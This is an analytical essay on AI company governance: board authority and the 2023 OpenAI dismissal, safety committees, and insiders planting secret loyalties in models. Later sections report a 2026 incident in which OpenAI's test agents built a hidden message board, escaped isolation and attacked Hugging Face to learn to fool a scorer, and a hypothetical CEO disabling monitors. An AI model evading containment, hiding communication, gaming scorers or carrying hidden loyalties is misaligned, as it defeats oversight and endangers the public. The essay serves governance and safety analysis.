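Nobody at SpaceX can dismiss Elon Musk without his consent. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. They used it on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. No court or shareholder had overruled them, but almost all of the staff had threatened to leave. Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. OpenAI's directors turned out to have very little real authority over their chief executive.

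### Why uninformed boards follow their chief executives

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, attribute the gap between formal authority and actual power to differences in information. In their model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent works for the principal. One of their examples is a board and its management.

Suppose a company can choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates them, and some would do serious damage. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the chief executive learns this with probability *e*. If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. If only the chief executive is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and the board accepts because it expects to gain something from his choice and might pick a damaging project if it chose alone. If neither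 is informed, they do nothing. The chief executive's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the board could legally overrule him every time.

Suppose the board's favourite project is worth *B* to it, and the chief executive's favourite is worth *αB* on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choices serve the board. Before the cost of investigating, the board can expect to gain

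*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

A part-time board might learn enough to judge for itself 10% of the time, and a full-time chief executive 90% of the time. The board would then decide in 10% of cases and the chief executive in 81%, and nothing would happen in the other 9%. If *α* is 0.6, the board's expected gain is 0.586*B*. If the board were informed half of the time, the chief executive would decide in 45% of cases and the board's expected gain would rise to 0.77*B*, without any change to the charter.

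The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because a chief executive who expects the board to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. If his *e* fell to 0.5, the board would gain only 0.65*B*. Because close oversight discourages initiative in this model, some principals do better by knowing less. But Aghion and Tirole point out that closer checks simply improve behaviour where everyone knows in advance which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement. Planting a secret loyalty in a model is much more like embezzlement than like choosing a product, so the need to protect a chief executive's initiative is a weak argument against checks on insider misuse.

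The model also helps explain why boards stay uninformed. Becoming informed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to the board. When *e* is 0.9, this value falls from 0.73*B* at an *α* of 0.3 to 0.19*B* at an *α* of 0.9. Directors who believe that a capable chief executive shares their aims have little reason to investigate, and they find out late if they are wrong.

The chief executive may not want to help the board either. Let *β* be the fraction of his best outcome that he gets, on average, when the board chooses. He gains from making the board's investigations easier only if *β* is greater than *e*, the probability that he finds his favourite project. If *e* is 90%, he will volunteer information only if the board's choices give him, on average, more than 90% of what he wants.

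An uninformed board still has some leverage. If some proposals would seriously harm it, it can withhold approval until the chief executive shows, with evidence it can verify, that his is not one of them. Overruling him may also do harm. In an extension of the model, the principal loses something by reversing the agent's decision, and does so only if more than that is at stake. When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days.

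### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's nonprofit board during 2023. The six who remained were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three people who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive, and nobody outside the board had a vote. Sutskever, then the chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until the departures left a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

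On Thursday, 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman. They chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

The board told Altman by video call on Friday that he was fired. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, Altman testified in 2026 that he had warned the directors against announcing the firing in a blog post, which he called "a terrible way to execute it". They answered that it was too late to stop. The public statement accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions, learned of the firing only minutes before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers.

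By Saturday, investors and executives were pressing for Altman's return. A senior executive told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. The memo ruled out most of the reasons that might have persuaded employees to accept the dismissal.

On Sunday, Altman came to the office to negotiate. The board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati, who by then wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

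On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. The letter had about 500 signatures that morning and eventually more than 750, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The company had roughly 770 employees. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

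The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation. The directors' formal authority helped them obtain these concessions, because nobody had the legal power to remove them.

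Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety or finances had not caused the dismissal. In their view, Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board that month. There is reason for some caution about the findings, because the lawyers reported to directors who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. However, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

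### The evidence behind the dismissal

Musk's lawsuit later forced several of those involved to testify under oath. According to the Daily Journal, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". In the model's terms, *E* was close to zero, and most of what the outside directors learned came from two of Altman's executives.

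Sutskever testified that he sent the outside directors a 52-page memo after they asked him for supporting material. In it he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He sent it in a form that would disappear, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

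Sutskever had checked very little of what he wrote in the memo. For example, he repeated Murati's account of why Altman had left an earlier job without asking the colleague who had supposedly told her. Another allegation concerned what Altman had told Murati about a colleague's opinion on a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to that colleague, and in 2025 he still did not know whether the review had taken place. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain people, but he did not know whether they had. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

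Murati, the memo's main source, was also an unreliable ally for the board. She was in contact with Altman about his possible return while privately supporting the board's decision, according to the trial evidence summarised in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Her behaviour is understandable, since an executive who helps a board against her chief executive may soon be working for him again.

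### Why the dismissal did not last

One explanation is that OpenAI depended too heavily on its staff and on outside capital. Microsoft supplied money and computing power and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so researchers could have continued their work at Microsoft. If this is the whole explanation, even a board with perfect evidence would have failed unless it had waited for the share sale to close or secured Microsoft's support beforehand. The employees' threat to leave may have been partly a bluff, because moving to Microsoft would have put the value of their OpenAI shares at risk, but the directors had no safe way to find out.

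Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. This reply shocked many people, but it follows from the board's legal duty, which was to humanity, not to the company. The real disagreement was about whether Altman's conduct was bad enough to justify destroying the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances that would justify it, but he was certain that these did not.

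Another explanation is that the board prepared poorly, and that interviews, a written case and an early conversation with Microsoft could have changed the outcome. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so the directors probably had no plan for a revolt. But the more people a board consults, the more likely the chief executive is to find out. If it interviews ten people and each has a 5% chance of alerting him, the chance that he finds out is about 40%. The directors therefore had reason to hurry, though they could have planned the announcement better without telling anyone else.

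The board also had no successor whom the staff would accept. It appointed two interim chief executives within three days. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Drew noted in The Information that such a deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge. If the missing successor was the main problem, a board with even a weak case could have kept many researchers by first getting someone they respected to commit to the job.

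The board's secrecy about its reasons may also have mattered, since employees might have been more divided if it had published its case. Even Shear reportedly asked the directors for written evidence and was prepared to leave if he didn't get it. Weeks later, after the dispute was over, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

The 2026 trial offers a rough test of this last explanation. Several witnesses described Altman as untruthful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial*. When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He kept his job, and staff did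 not revolt. Publishing the accusations in 2023 would therefore probably not have been enough, though employees might have reacted differently before the share sale and if the board had asked for their support.

Dependence on staff and capital seems to have been the largest factor, because it gave the directors only days to win people over. The other problems meant that they used those days badly. A better-prepared board would probably have obtained a stronger settlement, but whether it could have kept Altman out is much less clear. A board might also be able to do more about insider misuse than these events suggest. Proof that a chief executive had ordered a secret loyalty would alarm employees far more than complaints about his honesty with colleagues, and with such proof the board might have won over some of the people who signed the letter.

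### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model without dismissing anyone. In November 2025, its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. He had to answer that question under oath in May 2026.

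Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models," according to Not For Private Gain's report on the trial transcript. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. These requests show how an uninformed principal can use its authority by withholding approval until the people with the information provide it.

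This is the best public evidence that formal authority over a frontier AI company works in practice. It probably works because a delay is much less disruptive than a dismissal. Employees keep their jobs and shares, and investors wait a little longer for revenue. But Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for things they would have accepted anyway.

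Counting delayed releases doesn't show how much power the committee has, because management also delays models on its own initiative. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The most informative case would be a release that the chief executive wanted and the committee stopped.

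Aghion and Tirole show that principals investigate less when a decision is urgent. If a new model will lead the market for a year, a two-week review uses up about 4% of that lead. If competitors will catch up in twelve weeks, the same review uses up about 17%. Faster competition therefore means that the committee uses up more of the company's lead when it exercises its power, even if the legal terms of that power stay the same.

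The committee's members are part-time and, as far as critics can tell, have no staff of their own. In November 2025, before Paul Christiano joined, three of its four members also sat on the company's board, according to The Independent. Not For Private Gain does not know whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. The company's chief compliance officer helps deliver the training on directors' divided loyalties. These criticisms rest largely on gaps in OpenAI's disclosures, so the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about.

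The power to delay a release also offers limited protection against insider misuse, because a chief executive could misuse a model inside the company without releasing it. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain them, though OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

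### What Anthropic's trustees learn about releases

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no comparable power over releases, but the company's safety policy entitled the trustees to advance notice of some decisions. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether safeguards were sufficient to go ahead with a more capable model. They had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the trustees before proceeding. The trustees could therefore object in time, but they had no veto, and much of their information came from the executives they were supposed to check. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the trust, and the company rewrote all of it in February 2026.

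There is no public sign that Anthropic's trustees have ever delayed or changed a release, but this is weak evidence that they have not. The public learned of the delays at OpenAI only because Musk sued, and Anthropic's trustees have not had to testify in a similar trial. They may well have influenced decisions in private. But they also left board seats unfilled for long periods, which suggests they were not using all their powers.

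### When formal power becomes real

A simple condition combines the lessons of the model with those of November 2023. Suppose directors believe with probability *p* that the chief executive is misusing the company's AI. Let *L* be the harm they would prevent by dismissing him, and *c* the cost of doing so, including lost staff and investment. Dismissal is worthwhile if

*pL* > *c*.

If *L* is 100 and *c* is 40, the directors need to be more than 40% confident. If they reduce *c* to 20, the threshold falls to 20%. Evidence that makes them 30% confident would be enough in the second case but not in the first. Boards can therefore strengthen their position by learning more or by making a dismissal less damaging.

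Directors need information that does not pass through the chief executive. In 2023, they relied on two executives who could lose their jobs for helping. A right to inspect records and regular private meetings with safety staff would be more reliable. If AI systems take over much of the staff's work, fewer employees will be able to notice misuse and bring screenshots to a director. However, the systems can leave detailed logs, which a board could examine with its own AI system. The logs help only if the chief executive cannot alter them or the system that reads them. A board worried about secret loyalties should not rely on the company's own model to read the logs.

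Part-time directors also need their own staff and lawyers. During the crisis, a lawyer for OpenAI told directors that they could be in breach of their duties if the company collapsed. Toner called this an "intimidation tactic", according to Fortune. Directors with experienced counsel can judge such a warning more calmly. Someone also has to be responsible for investigating, because, as Aghion and Tirole show, when several principals share the benefits of oversight, each may leave the work to the others. AI could make a board's own investigations much cheaper and search thousands of documents without alerting witnesses, but the directors would still need people willing to put their names to the conclusions.

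A successor is credible if they have agreed in advance and the senior staff would work for them. Boards can discuss succession every year so that raising the subject need not alert anyone. If AI systems hold more of the company's technical knowledge, a chief executive whose value lies in that knowledge becomes easier to replace. Control of the systems then matters more, because a dismissed chief executive who still had administrator access, or whose instructions the models had learned to prioritize, could remain in charge after the board had appointed someone else.

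A board also has more power when the company's funding does not depend on the chief executive. Altman testified that OpenAI had raised about $175 billion, according to Lopatto, and investors expected to fund the next round can threaten to withhold their money. They have less leverage over money the company has already raised, because shareholders of a listed company can sell their shares to each other but usually cannot demand their investment back. With automation, a company could need even more outside capital to pay for computing, or its AI systems could earn so much that it no longer needs investors. In the second case, investors could not force a board to reinstate a chief executive, but they also could not press a passive board to remove one.

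Finally, a board needs enough employees willing to stay to keep the company running, and OpenAI's directors did not have them. Employees' ability to walk out protected Altman in 2023, but it could also stop a chief executive whose orders they refused to carry out. If AI systems did most of the work, a walkout would have much less effect in either case. A board could dismiss a popular chief executive without losing the company, and a chief executive could misuse the company's AI without persuading many people to help. Formal authority would then give the board more power than it does now if the systems accepted instructions from whoever legally ran the company, but very little if they obeyed the chief executive personally.

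## How governance structure limits misuse of AI by insiders

People who seize power unlawfully have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to carry out their decisions, and any of these people may refuse or warn someone. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could do this work instead, so a would-be ruler would no longer depend on other people's help. It warns about heads of government and military commanders as well as company leaders. The leaders of an AI company start with an advantage because they control the training that determines whom the systems obey.

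### Losing the people who could refuse

One danger in the report is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to a single leader. A company could replace its engineers, lawyers and security staff with systems that do whatever the chief executive asks. The executive would not need to hide this, because people expect software to obey whoever runs it.

Insiders could also give a model a secret loyalty, which would be present wherever the model is used. Frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, and increasingly help develop their own successors.

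A leader could also keep the most capable systems to himself and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design while everyone else has weaker ones.

Employees can limit misuse by refusing to take part or by reporting it, but this protection weakens when a plan needs fewer of them. Suppose a plan needs *n* employees, and each would independently refuse or report it with probability *q*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *q* is 10%, a plan that needs 20 people has a 12% chance of getting through. If AI systems that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81%. Real conspirators choose their helpers carefully, so the 12% figure is probably too low, but replacing employees with obedient AI systems would still make the plan more likely to get through.

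Developers could, however, train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even when the request comes from inside the company, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Such systems might protect the public better than employees, who can be swayed by threats to their families or offers of shares. But copies of the same model tend to respond alike, so a thousand copies don't provide a thousand independent chances of refusal. Whoever controls the training can also change how all of them respond.

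### Evidence from experiments and deployed models

Researchers have already planted secret loyalties in models that anyone can download. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that these loyalties can escape auditors who only question a model and read its answers. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches xAI's Grok 4, which users saw looking up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said this happened because the model could identify which company had made it. If so, nobody planted the behaviour. It was also easy to detect, because users could see the searches.

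Models may also favour whoever they report to without any special training. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should cut from research or marketing. A large enough cut would lift earnings past the threshold for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. Two sentences told each model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor.

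That gap is small and could be chance (*p* = 0.065). A follow-up gives it some support, because the four models tested responded more strongly when the bonus went to their own supervisor than when it went to another executive. Three of the original eight models showed no significant tendency to help the chief executive, and most of the eight were old by 2026. The experiment still gives a board reason not to rely on an AI system that reports to the person it is supposed to check.

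Estimates of how likely deliberate misuse is are little more than guesses. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives its team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, which range from 2% to 20% if AI systems do not themselves take over. The scenario requires one company with a commanding lead, a power-hungry person in charge of it, and developers who can give AI systems the goals they want even though nobody can reliably check what goals the systems have. AI Futures Project points out that the lack of reliable checks might also deter a plotter, who could not be sure that the systems were loyal to him.

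*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more hopeful, arguing that hidden loyalties should be easier to catch than bad goals that arise by accident. A human has to give the order, probably in plain language to an AI system, so a company can search its records of requests. Auditors can test for loyalty to a short list of people, perhaps 25 company and state leaders. A rival company's model probably doesn't share the loyalty, so it can check the suspect model's work.

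These are good arguments, but they hold only if someone is free to investigate. A chief executive who controls the records, chooses the tests and decides whether a rival's model may inspect the company's can remove all of these advantages. Kwon and colleagues conclude that hidden loyalties need technical defences because they are designed to escape ordinary oversight. That seems right, as long as someone the chief executive cannot dismiss can order the tests and see the results.

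### An invented case

No publicly known case of insiders misusing AI has yet tested any frontier AI company's governance structure, so this section uses a hypothetical case.

Suppose the chief executive of Larkspur, an AI company, wants its next model to serve him. On day 0, he assigns the work of altering the model to an internal AI system that refuses nothing and keeps no record of its conversations. The work requires access he doesn't have, so he asks two security employees to grant it and to switch off some monitors, telling them he is hunting for a spy. The altered model is ready on day 14. It will start helping to train its successor on day 30, and Larkspur plans to release it on day 60. The dates are made up, but the unlogged system and the cover story come from the AI Futures Project's scenario.

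Very few people are in a position to notice. Most of the evidence is in records of what AI agents did, and people hardly ever read them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports, using Anthropic's published figures, that automated monitors flag about 100,000 of these records a week and people review about 50. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged records, and at most about one in a million of all records. Reviewers don't choose at random, so an alarming record is more likely to be read, but at Larkspur the most relevant monitors are off. The most likely source of a warning is one of the two security employees, who knows only that the chief executive wanted unusual access.

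Suppose the employee tells an outside director on day 10. The director hires specialists, who finish copying the records and examining the model on day 20. The board meets and votes by day 22, and staff withdraw the chief executive's access on day 23, a week before the model would have started work on its successor. The table shows how the same case would go under structures like those of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

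| | Nonprofit control | Trust control | Founder control, with the founder as chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know | The safety committee, before a release | The trustees, if they ask the right question | Nobody above him |
| Who may forbid the order | The company's board; the committee can stop the release | Four of the seven directors | Nobody inside the company |
| Who can enforce the ban | A new chief executive, or a court at an attorney general's request | A new chief executive | Courts and prosecutors; staff can only refuse |
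| When it could end | Day 23, or about day 37 if the nonprofit must first replace the company's board | Day 23 if the seventh director agrees; otherwise no clear date | No clear date |

The two extra weeks under nonprofit control are an assumption, and probably optimistic, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board they would be voting to remove. Under trust control, the trustees can do little if their own three directors already want to act and the seventh does not.

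Founder control limits misuse best when the wrongdoer is a hired chief executive. Alphabet has a hired chief executive, and if he or she misused AI, the two founders could replace a board that hesitated to act, perhaps within days.

Ten days is also optimistic for the investigation. The lawyers who reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal finished nearly four months after it. At that pace, Larkspur's board would get the findings around day 120, two months after the release.

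The directors could avoid this by freezing the model first and investigating afterwards. A freeze does much less harm than a dismissal, so weaker evidence can justify it. If a two-week freeze does 2 units of harm and would prevent 100, a suspicion of just over 2% is enough. The security employee's story might justify a freeze on day 11, but it could not justify a dismissal. At Larkspur the freeze would have to cover internal use, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's safety committee could order such a freeze.

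Dismissing the chief executive doesn't remove the loyalty from the model. To do that, Larkspur's staff would have to return to a version from before day 0 and repeat the later training. If the altered model had already worked on a successor, they could not safely trust the successor either.

### Four possible wrongdoers

| Wrongdoer | Managers and security staff | Board of directors | Whoever elects the board | Courts and public officials |
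|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling founder | Can refuse or report, at the risk of their jobs | Can object and cause delay, but cannot keep him out | No check, because he elects the board | The main remaining check, but slow and dependent on evidence |
| Chief executive without control | Can refuse, or go to the directors | Can dismiss him | Can replace a board that protects him | Can act on evidence from the board or staff |
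| Small executive group | May have no honest superior to tell | Can dismiss them all, if it can run the company without them | Can replace the board, unless the group has enough of the votes | Can act, and may persuade one member to testify |
| Employee with privileged access | Can withdraw access the same day | Should make sure that managers investigated | Rarely needed | Can prosecute |

The usual picture of an insider fits only the last row of the table. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes insiders as people with legitimate access and high technical ability who are limited to their own access and expertise. But a chief executive can order staff to grant more access, and an AI system can supply the expertise. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that senior executives will also be among the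 last people whose jobs AI takes over. Their position therefore becomes stronger as the staff around them shrinks.

A small executive group is harder to stop than a single chief executive because its members can vouch for one another, and the board's obvious successor may be one of them. Anthropic's structure is noticeably weaker against such a group than against a single founder, because any four founders can direct the Class F votes.

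### Charter terms and operating rules

A charter can secure the power to remove a chief executive, give an outside body a right to information, and require an independent audit. It is poorly suited to detailed rules on how to train models, because charters are hard to amend and engineers may change their methods several times a year.

The right to information may become more important as chief executives start to rely on AI for advice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can take a difficult problem either to the board or to a private AI adviser. Asking the board for help suggests that he is not very able, which makes the board more likely to replace him. As the adviser improves, he asks the board less often and the directors learn less. Shareholders then do best to choose a friendlier board that he isn't afraid to consult, but this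 makes him harder to dismiss. Giving the directors AI too helps, but it reverses the result only if they gain considerably more from it than he does.

The model covers ordinary business decisions, not misuse. An insider planning misuse would hide it even from a friendly board, so making the board friendlier would reduce monitoring and gain nothing. *AI and corporate governance*, an INSEAD working paper, is more optimistic and suggests that AI could help boards overcome their long-standing lack of information and time. Either view could be right, depending on whether the directors' AI system can read the company's records without going through management.

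Auditors could do some of this reading. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) observes that outside checks on frontier companies still mostly cover narrow technical matters, such as whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. An auditor who also checked whether people followed the company's own rules might have asked why Larkspur's monitors were off. The charter would need to let the board or an outside body appoint the auditor, because an auditor whom the chief executive can replace can do little to constrain him.

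Operating rules have to limit misuse by insiders from day to day. Anyone who wanted to change a model's training or switch off a monitor, including the chief executive, would need the agreement of a second person from another department. Access records that nobody could alter would show who had done what. Before the company used a new model internally, a separate team would check its training data and look for signs of tampering. IAPS's *AI Integrity* recommends measures of this kind. AI Futures Project would also apply a developer's published rules of behaviour to the models the developer uses internally, so that no executive has a private system that never refuses a request.

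xAI showed in May 2025 why shared approval has to be more than a custom. Its chatbot Grok had begun to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and had got around the company's review process. Users noticed quickly because the change was so crude. A careful insider who altered a model's training would leave much less for them to see.

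At Larkspur, the second approver would probably also work for the chief executive, who could suspend the rules if they were only company policy. Giving an outside shareholder a veto over relaxing the rules would make suspending them harder, and engineers could still tighten them at any time.

A company can have reasons to adopt such rules even if it trusts its chief executive. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists foreign hackers, employees and misaligned AI systems among those who might tamper with training data. Much of the protection against them would also work against a chief executive who isn't exempt from it.

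### Objections to relying on boards and outside bodies

Boards may act too slowly to stop misuse. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the government puts an oversight committee in charge of the company and takes away the chief executive's special access, but by then the AI systems already serve him. If AI made research at Larkspur five times faster, the 30 days before the model began work on its successor would shrink to six, and the security employee's warning on day 10 would come too late. In the scenario's endnotes, AI Futures Project acknowledges this timing problem and calls for tamper-proof oversight of all employees before AI systems can hide their goals. The board would then need to put the checks in place early and find out at once if anyone switches them off.

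Directors may also join a plot. If each of seven directors had an independent 10% chance of joining, the chance of a corrupt majority would be only about 0.3%. If they all owed their seats to one person and followed his lead, the chance would be close to the chance that he was corrupt. It therefore matters a great deal that different people choose the directors. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing information and advanced capabilities with several independent bodies, so that nobody has to rely on the honesty of one. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly favours several partly independent centres that watch one another, each with some power of its own.

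An outside body with control over a company can itself be captured. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert access to frontier companies by the time AI research is automated, and a trust with three members, as Anthropic's had in spring 2026, gives them few people to compromise. The danger depends on the body's powers. If it can only inspect, delay and veto, whoever captures it can protect a bad chief executive or obstruct a good one, but cannot order anyone to train a disloyal model. The right to elect directors is more dangerous, because a captured trust could choose directors who would appoint its own chief executive. Shared approval requirements should therefore apply equally to a new chief executive, and trustees should have no direct access to the models.

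Defenders of founder control can argue that a company without a dominant owner is easier for an investor or a government to take over. This is true of takeovers through share purchases, since a buyer with enough money could eventually elect the board of a company with one vote per share and no other protection. American authorities can block foreign buyers on national security grounds, but this power doesn't cover domestic buyers.

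A government, however, can take control of a company's resources without buying shares. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the president uses emergency powers to give the leading company its rivals' computers, regardless of who owns the rivals. An official who wants a company's quiet cooperation may even find it easier to pressure one founder than a divided board. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), the law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded from OpenAI's crisis that a company serious about its social purpose has to constrain both investors and executives. A special share that elects directors, like the one Anthropic's trust holds, can stop a buyer from taking those seats, and it does not give a founder control of the rest.

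## What crises and outside pressure have changed after founding

Frontier AI companies changed many of their safety practices in 2026, often after something had gone wrong. A change that management can undo is only a policy and can do little to restrain a chief executive. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general included some decision rights, but nearly all the changes companies made on their own initiative in 2026 were policies.

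### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software to their isolated machines. The agents turned the service into a message board and found a way through it to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the message board. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

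The agents crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and the agents soon had a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible hacking problems to solve, and they broke in mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's security staff began to uncover this on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach and 68 days after the first note.

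The attack was not insider misuse, since no executive ordered it, but a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model could exploit the same weaknesses. Staff saw warning signs that did not reach the people who could act on them, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or ignored. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

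### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack, paused some training of models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, another model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the network settings. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

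These pauses were expensive, which is good evidence that OpenAI's management took the problem seriously. But management decided when each pause began and ended, and could decide against the next one if a competitor were closer behind.

The new operating rules may matter more for insider misuse. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it. ITHome describes a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If an alert stops the work by default, a chief executive who wants to continue must ask someone to restart it, and that person becomes a witness to the request. However, management wrote these rules and can presumably make exceptions.

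OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough. The framework had set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous category. OpenAI intended to add them before a model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite only when its Astra model was already close. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Management will be tempted to reduce that overhead once public attention has moved on.

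OpenAI's preparedness team did this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Nothing public suggests that the attack led to new powers for either OpenAI board, and the company's August account mentions none. When he joined the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His expertise may help the committee use its existing powers better.

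In November, OpenAI described a safety review that each model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the committee "may" oversee the company's decisions at these stages. A right to approve the move to employee use would add to the committee's power, because it would cover models used only inside the company. The committee may already have this right, but OpenAI's wording does not suggest that it sees every case.

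### The limits of an invited investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. This was far more access than outsiders usually get.

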